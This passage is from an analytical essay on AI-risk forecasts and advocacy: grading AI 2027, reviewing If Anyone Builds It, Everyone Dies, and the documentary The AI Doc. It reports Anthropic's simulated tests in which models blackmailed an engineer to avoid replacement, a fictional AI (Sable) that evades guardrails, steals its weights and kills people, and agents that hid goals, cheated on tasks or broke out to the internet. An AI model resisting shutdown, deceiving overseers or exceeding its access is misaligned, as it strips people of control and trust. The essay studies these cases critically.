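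| AI automates much coding in early 2026 | Largely right. Anthropic staff surveyed in April put the speed-up at about four times, though a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 |
| China pools its companies' AI work in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months, on one index |
| China has 12% of the world's AI computing power | Still a reasonable guess, on poor data |
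| The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Doubtful, since leading companies are not secure against their own AI agents |
| The public gives AI growing importance | The biggest error. The chosen survey showed no rise |

METR thought its figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. The figure from the staff survey is probably too high.

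Lifland and colleagues are also grading their own forecast, and their choices affect the score. In August they dropped some older predictions from the calculation, and one of them suggested in the comments that public opinion should perhaps not have counted, since public attention does not make AI improve faster. Even so, a score of around 75% is impressive for a forecast that many readers dismissed as science fiction. The score covers the easier part of the story, though. The theft of Agent-2, the superhuman coder and the discovery that Agent-4 is lying are all set in 2027, so nobody can grade them as of December 2026.

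### What the detail adds

Lifland defends the detail in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specifics is valuable even when each one is unlikely. On timing, the record mostly supports him. titotal could find the bug because the code was public, and anyone can see that China has not pooled its AI companies. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* can't be checked this way because he avoided naming a year. However, titotal checked the supplement, and the story itself doesn't mention that doublings shrink by 10%. The detail also helps much less in judging the premise that training will produce an Agent-4. A year of predictions about chips and coding can come true without showing whether a future system will want to deceive its makers.

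Adding detail to a story makes it feel more likely, even though it makes the story less likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In the early 1980s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people the following year. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group, who had a cause they could picture, gave higher estimates, even though the first question already covered floods caused by a California earthquake.

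*AI 2027* explains throughout what causes its events. If five of those events each have a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and every further event lowers it. This does not make takeover by a misaligned AI unlikely, because it could happen in other ways, even if China never stole a model. Yudkowsky's complaint about splitting arguments into stages rests on the same point. The two endings help a little by showing that the outcome depends on a decision. But both lead to superintelligence within about a year of that decision, so neither helps a reader picture slower progress.

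### A year in the title

When Kokotajlo began drafting, his median forecast was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, as Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

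The most likely year for AGI to arrive can be well before the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but a title naming that year would leave out that the median is 2029 and that there is an 80% chance AGI doesn't arrive in 2027.

Many news reports treated 2027 as a firm prediction and the revisions of the following winter as a retreat. The Argentine site Ekko Noticias, in *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad*, claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain spends that month trying to align Agent-3, and AI kills humanity three years later, in only one of the endings. Antena 3, whose headline means roughly "The end is coming later", noted that 2027 had been only the most likely date, but it also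 reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. Compared with the year in the scenario's title, that looks like a seven-year delay, but Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years.

AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared an old most-likely year with a new median, and attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast that came from Lifland's settings. Both complaints are fair, but the authors had put the year in the title and most of the doubt in supplements and expandable boxes. More than seven months passed after publication before they added, in November 2025, a plain statement that they did not know when AGI would arrive.

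## Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025)

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They think somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless governments prevent it, and their title is a flat prediction of what would happen next. They spend little time on when it will be built, so they avoid the considerable trouble that the year in its title caused for *AI 2027*.

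In 2000, Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI because he wanted to build a superintelligence himself, but he soon came to see the project as dangerous, as Clara Collier (2025) recounts in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book in the magazine Asterisk. MIRI (2025) told its donors that it worked mainly on technical research until about 2022 and then turned to warning people about the danger. By then Yudkowsky had lost most of his hope. On 1 April 2022, in a post framed as a joke but meant seriously, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

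The book's main claim has conditions that its title leaves out. Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. They allow that a much better science of AI might one day make superintelligence safe. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* expresses some sympathy for this claim, but criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for also stating or implying the title's claim without these conditions, and for switching between the two.

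The difference can be large. Suppose someone gives extinction a 90% chance if a company builds superintelligence with current techniques, and a 20% chance if researchers first find much better ones. If they consider the two cases equally likely, their overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%. That person nearly agrees with the full claim but thinks the title is only slightly more likely than not to be true.

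### Grown, not crafted

The first of the book's three parts sets out the argument, starting with how companies make AI systems. Engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, in a repeating structure. An automatic procedure then works through trillions of words over several months, adjusting the weights to improve the model. The result is useful, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and see what the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe these systems as "grown, not crafted". They compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

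They then argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in a sense that involves no feelings. Stockfish, a leading chess program, behaves as though it wants to win, because it protects its queen and finds a new plan when an opponent spoils the old one. An AI needs the same persistence to finish a long project.

Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy with evolution to explain why they expect AI systems to develop goals their developers didn't intend. Natural selection favours traits that leave more copies of an organism's genes, but few people try to leave as many copies of their genes as they can. Instead, they like sugar and fat, because those tastes led their ancestors to nutritious food. Now that people can make foods like ice cream, those tastes are no longer a good guide to nutrition. Similarly, rewarding an AI system for being helpful may give it drives that merely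 coincided with helpfulness during training, and these could lead it to behave very strangely once it has options it never had before.

This worry differs from the one in the King Midas story. MIRI's *The Problem*, a free essay that makes the same overall case, distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal for a system, from inner alignment, which is getting the chosen goal into the system. Midas and the paperclip factory are stories about outer alignment, because the magic or the machine does exactly what somebody asked. MIRI thinks developers are nowhere near being able to build a machine that does that. It compares the inner alignment problem to summoning a demon, which need not do what the summoner says.

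The book then makes the familiar argument that a machine with strange purposes would have little use for people but would want the resources they live on. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would no more happen to create a flourishing human future than people happen to build their houses from a prime number of stones. They compare humanity in a conflict with such a machine to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

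The evolution analogy shows that strong selection for a simple target need not produce a creature that pursues the target. The software agent that collected keys instead of opening chests shows the same thing on a small scale. But the analogy is a poor guide to how far an AI's goals will stray. Kraus points out that no engineer paused evolution to check its progress, or tried some clever test cases and made changes. Dog breeders do something closer to that, and they mostly get the dogs they want. MIRI accepts that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both find simple solutions that barely work and then build on them. The comparison with breeding is also limited because an AI, unlike a dog, might work out what its tests are for.

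Collier thinks that AI systems being "grown" may even count against the conclusion, because companies train them on text full of human values and ways of thinking. When chatbots have harmed people, the causes have been easy to understand, such as flattery that keeps users coming back. She also notices that Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand. His reason then was that a machine's values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. If that is still his real reason, the argument in chapter two is irrelevant.

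Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien's anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), describes how swarms of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Nobody had intended this, and it fits instrumental convergence. But the agents also behaved in very human ways: they argued, put pressure on one another, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves. So Collier seems to be right that today's systems are not very alien, but the book's argument doesn't need them to be, because an AI with ordinary human ambition and far more than human ability would be dangerous enough.

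### Sable

Chapters seven to nine tell the story of Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when the book appeared, by the time it finishes training. Sable gets around its guardrails, steals its own weights and runs an unmonitored copy of itself. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a true superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Finally, it covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels and sends probes into space.

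Scott Alexander notes in his Astral Codex Ten review that Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one example of how disaster could happen, and say that nobody can know the details. The caveat is reasonable, because a person can be sure of losing to Stockfish without knowing which moves it will play. Anyone who could predict the moves would be as good at chess as Stockfish. Unlike *AI 2027*, the story therefore isn't meant as a forecast that readers can check month by month.

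The story shows the right mechanism, since Sable kills people in pursuit of something else, but it is less convincing in showing that people would lose. Kraus reads it as a list of chances to stop Sable. Sable's developers notice it thinking in a new language they can't yet interpret, but they carry on. Better security at the company might have stopped the theft of the weights, and better security at the laboratories might have stopped the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a superintelligence would find another route if one were closed. But Sable is not a superintelligence until late in the story, and any of these safeguards might have worked before then.

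### Eight chips

In the third part of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current plans to make superintelligence safe would fail. They instead want an international treaty to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence and to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier notes that the largest training runs used tens of thousands of chips, so the limit is more than a thousand times lower.

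The limit follows from Yudkowsky and Soares's beliefs about intelligence, though it looks arbitrary. They think an AI can make itself far more capable by rewriting its own code. If so, a small amount of hardware may be enough to produce a dangerous AI, and a treaty that controls only giant data centres wouldn't cover it. Someone who thinks progress depends mostly on huge amounts of computing power would set the limit much higher.

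In *The end is nigh*, a hostile review, The Spectator's reviewer criticizes the proposal to enforce a treaty by having nuclear powers ready to strike any country that continues the research. The reviewer thinks this would have a huge chance of starting a nuclear war, and doubts that China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI.

Whether the ban is worth the risk of war depends heavily on how likely extinction is without it. As an illustration, we can assume that enforcing the ban halves the risk from AI but brings a 20% risk of nuclear war, and treat the war as equally bad. If extinction is 90% likely without the ban, the ban removes 45 percentage points of risk and adds 20. If extinction is 10% likely, close to Carlsmith's revised estimate, the ban removes 5 points and adds 20. This is an important reason why many people in AI safety accept most of the book's argument but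 reject the ban. Collier adds that the mainstream organisations think such limits would wreck the world economy and that governments would never adopt them.

### The book, the essay and the supplement

MIRI has published the case in three forms: the book, *The Problem*, and a large online supplement. MIRI said it wrote *The Problem* separately and kept it free because the book is long and costs money. In the supplement, which is arranged by chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections they left out of the book.

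| | Book | *The Problem* | Supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Extinction is over 90% likely without an aggressive policy response soon | Same as the book |
| Rapid self-improvement | Two sentences in the introduction, then a large part in the story | A direct argument from computer speed and feedback loops | More on why the first dangerous AI differs from safe ones |
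| Some objections answered | AI might keep people as workers, trading partners or pets | AI might gain by trading with people; developers might deceive it | Weaker AIs could help with alignment; the public might take fright in time |
| Policy | A treaty, with monitoring of chips | An "off switch" for AI development | A draft treaty with notes |

A reader of the book alone misses an estimate of the risk and most of the argument about speed. The estimate puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments fail to act, which is alarming but leaves some room for survival. On speed, *The Problem* has the reader imagine a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people do, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that their inventions would not arrive 10,000 times sooner, just as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't make a shopping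 trip a hundred times shorter. It expects such minds to run simulations that take little computing power and to prefer tiny machines, which they could build and test quickly.

The essay also includes a milder proposal, an off switch. Governments would need to know who runs the largest AI projects, where the chips are and who can order a shutdown. They would build the switch now and decide later whether to use it, and it would also help with smaller accidents. Someone who thinks extinction is only 10% likely could support this, but a reader who knows only about the eight-chip limit might not realize that MIRI had suggested it.

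MIRI's essay *The Problem* is also careless in places. It claims that almost as soon as AI can do something at all, it does it vastly better than any human. One commenter objected that this had not been true of chess, mathematics, writing code or recognising dogs in pictures. Another defended the basic point but agreed that the wording was "decidedly hyperbolic".

The supplement contains replies that a sceptical reader of the book would most want, but some make stronger claims than the objections they answer. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares write, in discussing whether AI could help solve alignment, that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right.

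### Whether the argument needs a fast takeoff

Collier's main criticism is that the book depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from below human ability to far above it, and barely defends that assumption. Responding to an early version of her review, Yudkowsky said he doesn't think his arguments depend on a fast takeoff.

The main point in dispute is a claim from the third part of the book: "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Engineers usually learn from failures, which is impossible if the failure kills everyone. If each method of alignment has a 30% chance of working, a single attempt has a 70% chance of ending in disaster. If people could survive their failures and try ten unrelated methods, the chance of all ten failing would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

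Yudkowsky is right that this argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capability. However slowly AI improves, there must be a first system that could defeat humanity, and nobody can test beforehand how it will behave when it has that power. MIRI compares such testing to deciding whether to trust someone with great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. The person is equally clever in the game, but has something to gain only when the power is real.

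But the argument also depends on the claim that what people learn from safe systems will fail on the first dangerous one. Gradual progress would greatly weaken this claim, because if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the first dangerous one will closely resemble models that people have studied for months. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The two places differ, but seldom in a way that affects the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare the problem to testing a spacecraft on Earth and sending it to Mars. Neither comparison settles whether alignment methods will carry over, because that depends on the methods and the models.

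Slower progress lowers the risk, as it does in Carlsmith's argument, but does not eliminate it. Collier is therefore right that the case for near-certain extinction depends on a fast takeoff, though some danger remains without one. She also fairly criticizes the book's tone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare researchers who hope to solve alignment to alchemists with grand theories about turning lead into gold. Collier replies that real alchemists, including Isaac Newton, kept painstaking laboratory notes. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* adds that work on AI safety has not failed as consistently as alchemy did.

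Events since the book came out have moved closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view of how fast AI could advance. In September 2025, Collier could still write that AI had followed fairly predictable trends and had spent plenty of time between the village idiot and Einstein, a gap Yudkowsky once expected it to cross almost instantly. In November 2026, METR published a report on how fast AI research was accelerating. Afterwards, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #194*, Daniel Kokotajlo made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline scenario, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "material risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also takes that danger seriously, but thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much. An acceleration over months is still not the leap from harmless to unbeatable that would make earlier research useless, and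 the book does little to explain why such a leap would happen.

### Parables and evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares open many chapters with parables, and they devote three chapters to Sable. Miller (2025), in *The cause of AI safety deserves better than this*, responded by opening his review with a parable of his own, about an adventurer, a sage and a sealed brass vessel. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses more disappointment, because the reviewer had looked forward to a detailed account of how modern AI works, why advanced versions could be dangerous and why current safety efforts would probably fail, and didn't find one.

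Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the point more forcefully. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their critics say what they do will destroy the world. They call the book the closest thing to a standard statement of the case for doom, but complain that it offers stories where readers would expect evidence.

Part of this complaint is unfair. Nobody can collect data on a superintelligence, because none exists, and a parable is a reasonable way to explain an unfamiliar idea. Yudkowsky and Soares also give arguments in chapter five, where they answer five reasons why an AI might let people live. Collier thinks some of their answers are good, but objects that they could have written all of them in 2008.

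The complaint is much stronger for claims that researchers can test now, such as what goals training produces. *The Problem* does cite experiments. In one, published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions during training, and it kept them secret during later tests. It also made clumsy calculations about when to lie so that the company would release it. The experiment shows that a model can hide a goal and that tests can miss it, but not that ordinary training creates such goals, since the researchers put this one there deliberately.

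Collier accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using evidence selectively. They cite Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, as an AI that developed in a strange way. They don't mention that developers have since learned to prevent most such outbursts. By September 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare.

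Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is very hard, and that a new chatbot is equally likely to behave badly or well. If bad behaviour would raise their estimate to 90%, good behaviour has to lower it to 70%, because the two possible results must average to the original 80%. They can't count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is very hard unless they would also count good behaviour as evidence against it.

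MIRI has a partial answer. If a treacherous turn of the kind Bostrom describes is possible, a chatbot's good behaviour is weak evidence of good intentions, so it might lower the estimated risk very little. But in that case Sydney's behaviour is also weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't treat Sydney as a warning while dismissing well-behaved chatbots as irrelevant.

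### Three open questions

Kraus argues that the conclusion depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before anyone builds one.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security to argue that alignment is hard. A fault in a probe may appear only after launch, a chain reaction can grow faster than its operators can respond, and a defence against an intelligent attacker has to hold even in the strangest cases. Each comparison identifies a real difficulty. But as Kraus says, other comparisons would make the task look easier, and we can't tell from the list how the difficulties add up.

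His main reason for hope is that AI could help with the research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that seeing a problem inside a model doesn't mean you can fix it. The first answer assumes that AI must solve the whole problem to be useful, but a model could suggest experiments, find bugs and check other people's work. The second answer is sounder, since a team that can detect a bad goal may still not know how to train a model without one.

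On who would win, Kraus notes that an AI has to run experiments in the physical world, and that billions of other AI agents may exist by then. Cheap models could read a powerful one's memory and messages and report anything suspicious. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't be able to align those agents either, so the AIs might side with one another. That is possible, but it means that who would win depends on how hard alignment is. If it is moderately hard instead of nearly impossible, people might have some reliable AI allies.

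The past year has clarified the third question most. In the story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules for AI, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks. Nobody suspects that an AI started the plague. Kraus found this seriously implausible in a world with such capable machines.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that both sides were partly right. People did work out that AI agents were responsible, and the news caused widespread alarm. But according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents had begun to break loose inside OpenAI in May and had soon reached the internet. The company gave only a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the situation was much worse than the first announcements had implied. People noticed more than the characters in the story do, but about two months late,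 which would be a long time if the agents had been as capable as Sable.

### Sales, reviews and influence

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI lists endorsements from the actress Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the economist Ben Bernanke, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a retired three-star general. MIRI reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book earned, but it had wanted to raise an alarm and had not expected to make money.

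Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. In *The Guardian*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky had once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity no later than 2010. But he added that a person can be overconfident and inconsistent, and repeatedly predict doom, "and still be right", and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve the argument. In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Alexander later called Marche's review "remarkably bad" and passed on another reader's correction that the book defines superintelligence on page 4, although Marche says it never does.

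Alexander recommended the book to general readers but was less certain of its main claim than Yudkowsky and Soares. He described its style as a bet that the public is tired of cautious, carefully tested messages. The reviewer for Transformer, an AI news site, had hoped for a book that would wake everyone up and lead to policies that avert disaster, but concluded that this "is not that book". The reviewer also noted that Yudkowsky has had a great deal of influence he didn't want. He introduced two founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, their first major backer, whose investment helped start the AI race.

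The evidence that the book changed minds in government comes mostly from MIRI. In an appeal for $6 million in donations at the end of 2025, MIRI wrote that several members of Congress, whom it didn't name, had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. It also said that its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier, and that news coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. MIRI said it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, but when a reader asked which of its past projects had succeeded and how it could tell, an employee answered that the book "feels like a slam dunk".

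In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing, recommended it and remarked that the title told the whole story. The title, however, omits the conditions in the book's argument. Sherman's endorsement was good publicity but weaker evidence that the book persuaded him, because he had already warned about superintelligence in a 2007 speech.

Outside observers saw less change. In 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced a podcast interview with Soares by saying that people had started using AI for work and children's birthday parties and stopped discussing the end of the world. Like MIRI's account, this is an impression rather than a measurement.

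On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026). The columnist wrote that Yudkowsky had tried for years, "with little luck", to convey the same urgency, and that legislators had largely avoided regulating AI until then. Yudkowsky proposed the name Coxon Day.

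Coxon's post had several advantages over the book. He had worked at two of the companies and had given up his job, and he posted after a summer in which AI agents had broken into another company's systems. The post was free and took a minute to read. Coxon wrote only that AI *could* kill everyone, a weaker claim than the book's title, and Evan Hubinger, a colleague still at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Some readers may have taken the post more seriously because they had already heard of the book, but nobody has measured how many.

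## The documentary The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist (2026)

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* follows Daniel Roher, a Canadian film-maker and expectant father, as he asks experts what kind of world his son will grow up in. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo both appear in it. Roher, who had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed the film with Charlie Tyrell. Netflix added it in the United States a week after Coxon resigned.

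Tristan Harris, one of the film's main interviewees, helped to start it. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harms of social media and AI. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira that people inside AI companies had called him around the time ChatGPT appeared and asked him to help raise the alarm. He suggested a film to friends who had made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and two of them, Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, became producers. Roher said after the premiere that he had turned the job down at first (Silverstein, 2026, *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*). The team held preliminary interviews with about 140 people, and Roher interviewed more than 40 for the film. Production was planned for one year but took three because the technology kept changing, Bui reports in *Could AI Make This Documentary?*

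### From dread to hope and back

The film presents the alarmed experts first. When Roher mentions a fear of humanity's collapse, Yudkowsky corrects this to "the abrupt extermination". Harris says some AI risk specialists he knows think their children won't live to start high school.

That line reports what some unnamed people think. Nonfics' *The AI Doc*, a favourable review, turns it into an interviewee's blunt prediction about children born today. The view is at the pessimistic end of the range of views. Expecting a small child not to reach high school means putting the chance of catastrophe above 50% by about 2040, while the median answer in the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders was 25% by 2100.

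The film keeps a good deal of the careful argument. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, its experts describe AI systems as grown rather than programmed. One illustrates the danger of an indifferent AI by comparing humanity to ants, which people kill without hatred when they build a road. But according to Pulliam-Moore's (2026) review for The Verge, *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece*, when an interviewee talks about a robot uprising, the film cuts to clips from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, which bring back the idea of hostile machines.

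It is harder to show on film why training would produce the wrong goal. MIRI's *The AI Doc* (2026), a guide for people who have just seen the documentary, explains this with an example. Suppose you train an AI to paint your house red, and it does. It might care about red houses, your approval, moving its arm in regular patterns, or bright colours. All four drives produce the same red house, so you can't tell which one the AI has until it is in a new situation.

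Roher's wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, then sends him to look for hope. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, think this is an excellent time to become a parent. Others promise cures, cheap energy and work that people do only for pleasure. An animation shows Roher's son living on an idyllic island, which later dissolves into a homeless encampment.

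In the third part, critics of the industry, including the journalist Karen Hao and Kokotajlo, discuss the companies and the harm they already do. Roher then questions three company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Empty chairs stand in for Mark Zuckerberg, who declined, and Elon Musk, who agreed and then withdrew.

Roher first concludes that he should be the best husband and father he can. Splice Today's *Will AI Destroy or Save the World?* (2026) reports that Lindy calls this "kumbaya bullshit". The film then moves on to regulation, openness and making companies liable for inadequate testing, which are much milder demands than the worldwide ban Yudkowsky wants.

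### Cinemas and streaming

The film premiered at the Sundance festival on 27 January 2026, and Focus Features released it in American cinemas on 27 March. It took $646,020 in its opening weekend and $1,271,825 in total, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*. At $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 people, far fewer than visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks.

Most viewers have probably seen it at home. When To Stream's *The AI Doc* (2026) reported that people could rent or buy it from 14 April and watch it on the streaming service Peacock from 15 May. Its ten-month Netflix run began on 15 September, according to Moore's *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’* (2026). That day, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that hundreds of millions of people could now see the film conveniently. That figure is for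 potential reach and doesn't measure how many people watched. Harris's earlier Netflix documentary, *The Social Dilemma*, reached 100 million people, by Shapira's account, so a large audience is at least possible.

### The model that blackmailed an engineer

The film uses a story about blackmail as part of its evidence that AI systems already seek power. An AI with access to a company's emails learns that it is about to be shut down and that an engineer is having an affair. It threatens to expose him unless he leaves it running. According to Splice Today, the film presents this as a simulated exercise, which it was.

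The story comes from tests that Anthropic published in 2025. After a first version with its own Claude Opus 4, the company tried 16 models from several developers. The researchers told each model that a company had bought it to work as an autonomous email agent, and gave it a harmless goal to pursue, as LawAI, a legal research organisation, explains. In the blackmail scenario the company was called Summit Bridge. It did not exist, and neither did the engineer or the affair. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* gives these results for five of the models, each from 100 runs:

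| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The word "simulated" understates how much the researchers had arranged. They gave the model a reason to act, a secret to use and hardly any other options. Anthropic wrote, in a summary Willison quotes, that models from every developer did harmful things in at least some cases "when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals". *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, a sceptical article, reports that in the first version of the experiment the researchers also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and that it resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs.

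Even so, nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. They found the secret and worked out how to use it, and the safety training of the time often failed to stop them. Anthropic also reports that the models acknowledged the ethical objections in their written reasoning and went ahead anyway. This is good evidence for Bostrom's point that a machine can understand what people want without acting on it, and it is consistent with instrumental convergence.

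The test can't tell us how often this would happen in ordinary use. That depends on two numbers:

blackmail per task = chance of such a situation × chance of blackmail in that situation

The experiment estimates only how often a model resorts to blackmail in a single scenario, not how often such situations arise. If one task in ten million put a model in a similar position, a 96% rate would mean about one case of blackmail in every ten million tasks. At a hundred million tasks a day, that would be almost ten cases daily. The rarity of the situation is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the result, but the result doesn't show the film's viewers that their chatbot is likely to threaten them.

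The result also does not show that Claude was afraid to die. The test set up a familiar plot, in which a machine facing shutdown finds an email revealing an engineer's wrongdoing, and a model trained on human writing may have continued it as a writer would. Anthropic later traced the behaviour to training data that included fiction about villainous AI. An unattributed 33-second video, transcribed by TubeScript, ends with someone asking whether anyone had taught the model to do this and being told that it "learned to do that on its own". The model may have learned it partly from stories like HAL's. That would make the test weaker evidence of a drive to survive, but an agent that imitates HAL can still do serious damage if it has access to real email.

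The film makes clear that the blackmail happened in a simulation, but people often leave this out when they retell the story. Silverstein, writing for the Sundance Institute, says an AI system learned to blackmail a chief executive because it "feared it would be replaced". This omits the simulation, turns the engineer into a chief executive and attributes fear to the model. In Tallerico's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, the AI "decided to blackmail to keep itself alive". Similar retellings appeared in the press before the film came out. Urbain (2025), in *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, mentions stress-testing in the headline, but the opening sentence says that Claude, under threat of being unplugged, lashed back at an engineer. On The Oprah Podcast's *Oprah & Tech Leaders on What AI Means for Your Job*, one of the Center for Humane Technology's founders did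 say that the emails were simulated, but he also described the model as thinking that it didn't want to be exterminated.

### Choosing whom to believe

Roher asks many of his interviewees whether this is a good time to have a child. The question suits a film because anyone can understand the answers. But the answers show how worried each person is while explaining very little about why they disagree.

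The film's optimists and pessimists may often not be disagreeing, because the optimists are mostly describing life with aligned AI and the pessimists life with misaligned AI. Both descriptions could be accurate, so a viewer needs to know how likely alignment is to work. Daniela Amodei, for example, says that society has to think about what it wants the technology to do for people, and MIRI objects that this assumes a machine far more capable than humans will do what they want.

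Altman comes close to that subject when Roher asks how the companies will keep people safe. He says that developers study a new model carefully, release it gradually, find out whether it is safe and then take the next step. Roher looks confused, and Altman adds that this is less flashy than a brilliant scientist discovering how to make AI perfectly safe. His answer leaves open how tests on one model could show that a much more capable one will be safe. MIRI says they can't, because the stronger model will have options that the weaker one never had. Collier and Yudkowsky had the same dispute over whether lessons from safe systems carry over to the first dangerous one. MIRI wants a ban and isn't neutral, but Altman's plan does depend on test results carrying over to more capable models.

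The company heads are more informative about competition. Altman says that OpenAI's lead has given it more room for testing, and that what it would do without the lead depends on who overtook it. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei tells Roher that "This train isn't going to stop" and that anyone who steps in front of it will get squished. The film is useful here because it shows both men describing the pressure that, in Carlsmith's argument, could keep people from correcting a problem in time.

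Viewers who don't know the premises of the argument for extinction risk can judge it on grounds that have little to do with it. A man called Adam, in the audience for The Oprah Podcast, said the film had given him amazing information on both sides. He left feeling less scared, because the experts treated intelligence as data and never talked about consciousness. But the argument doesn't require a conscious machine. This is only one anecdote, though it shows how a viewer can hear both sides and still misunderstand what they disagree about.

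Roher calls himself an apocaloptimist in the film's title. He told Toronto Life in *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human* that an apocaloptimist refuses to choose between AI that ends the world and AI that saves it. This is an appealing attitude to life, but it leaves open how big the danger is. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% and someone with a p(doom) of 50% can both believe in promise and peril, but they should want very different policies. Roher seems to have become more worried since the film came out. In October 2026, after a series of AI-driven hacks, he said he was "really scared", according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026).

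### Too much access

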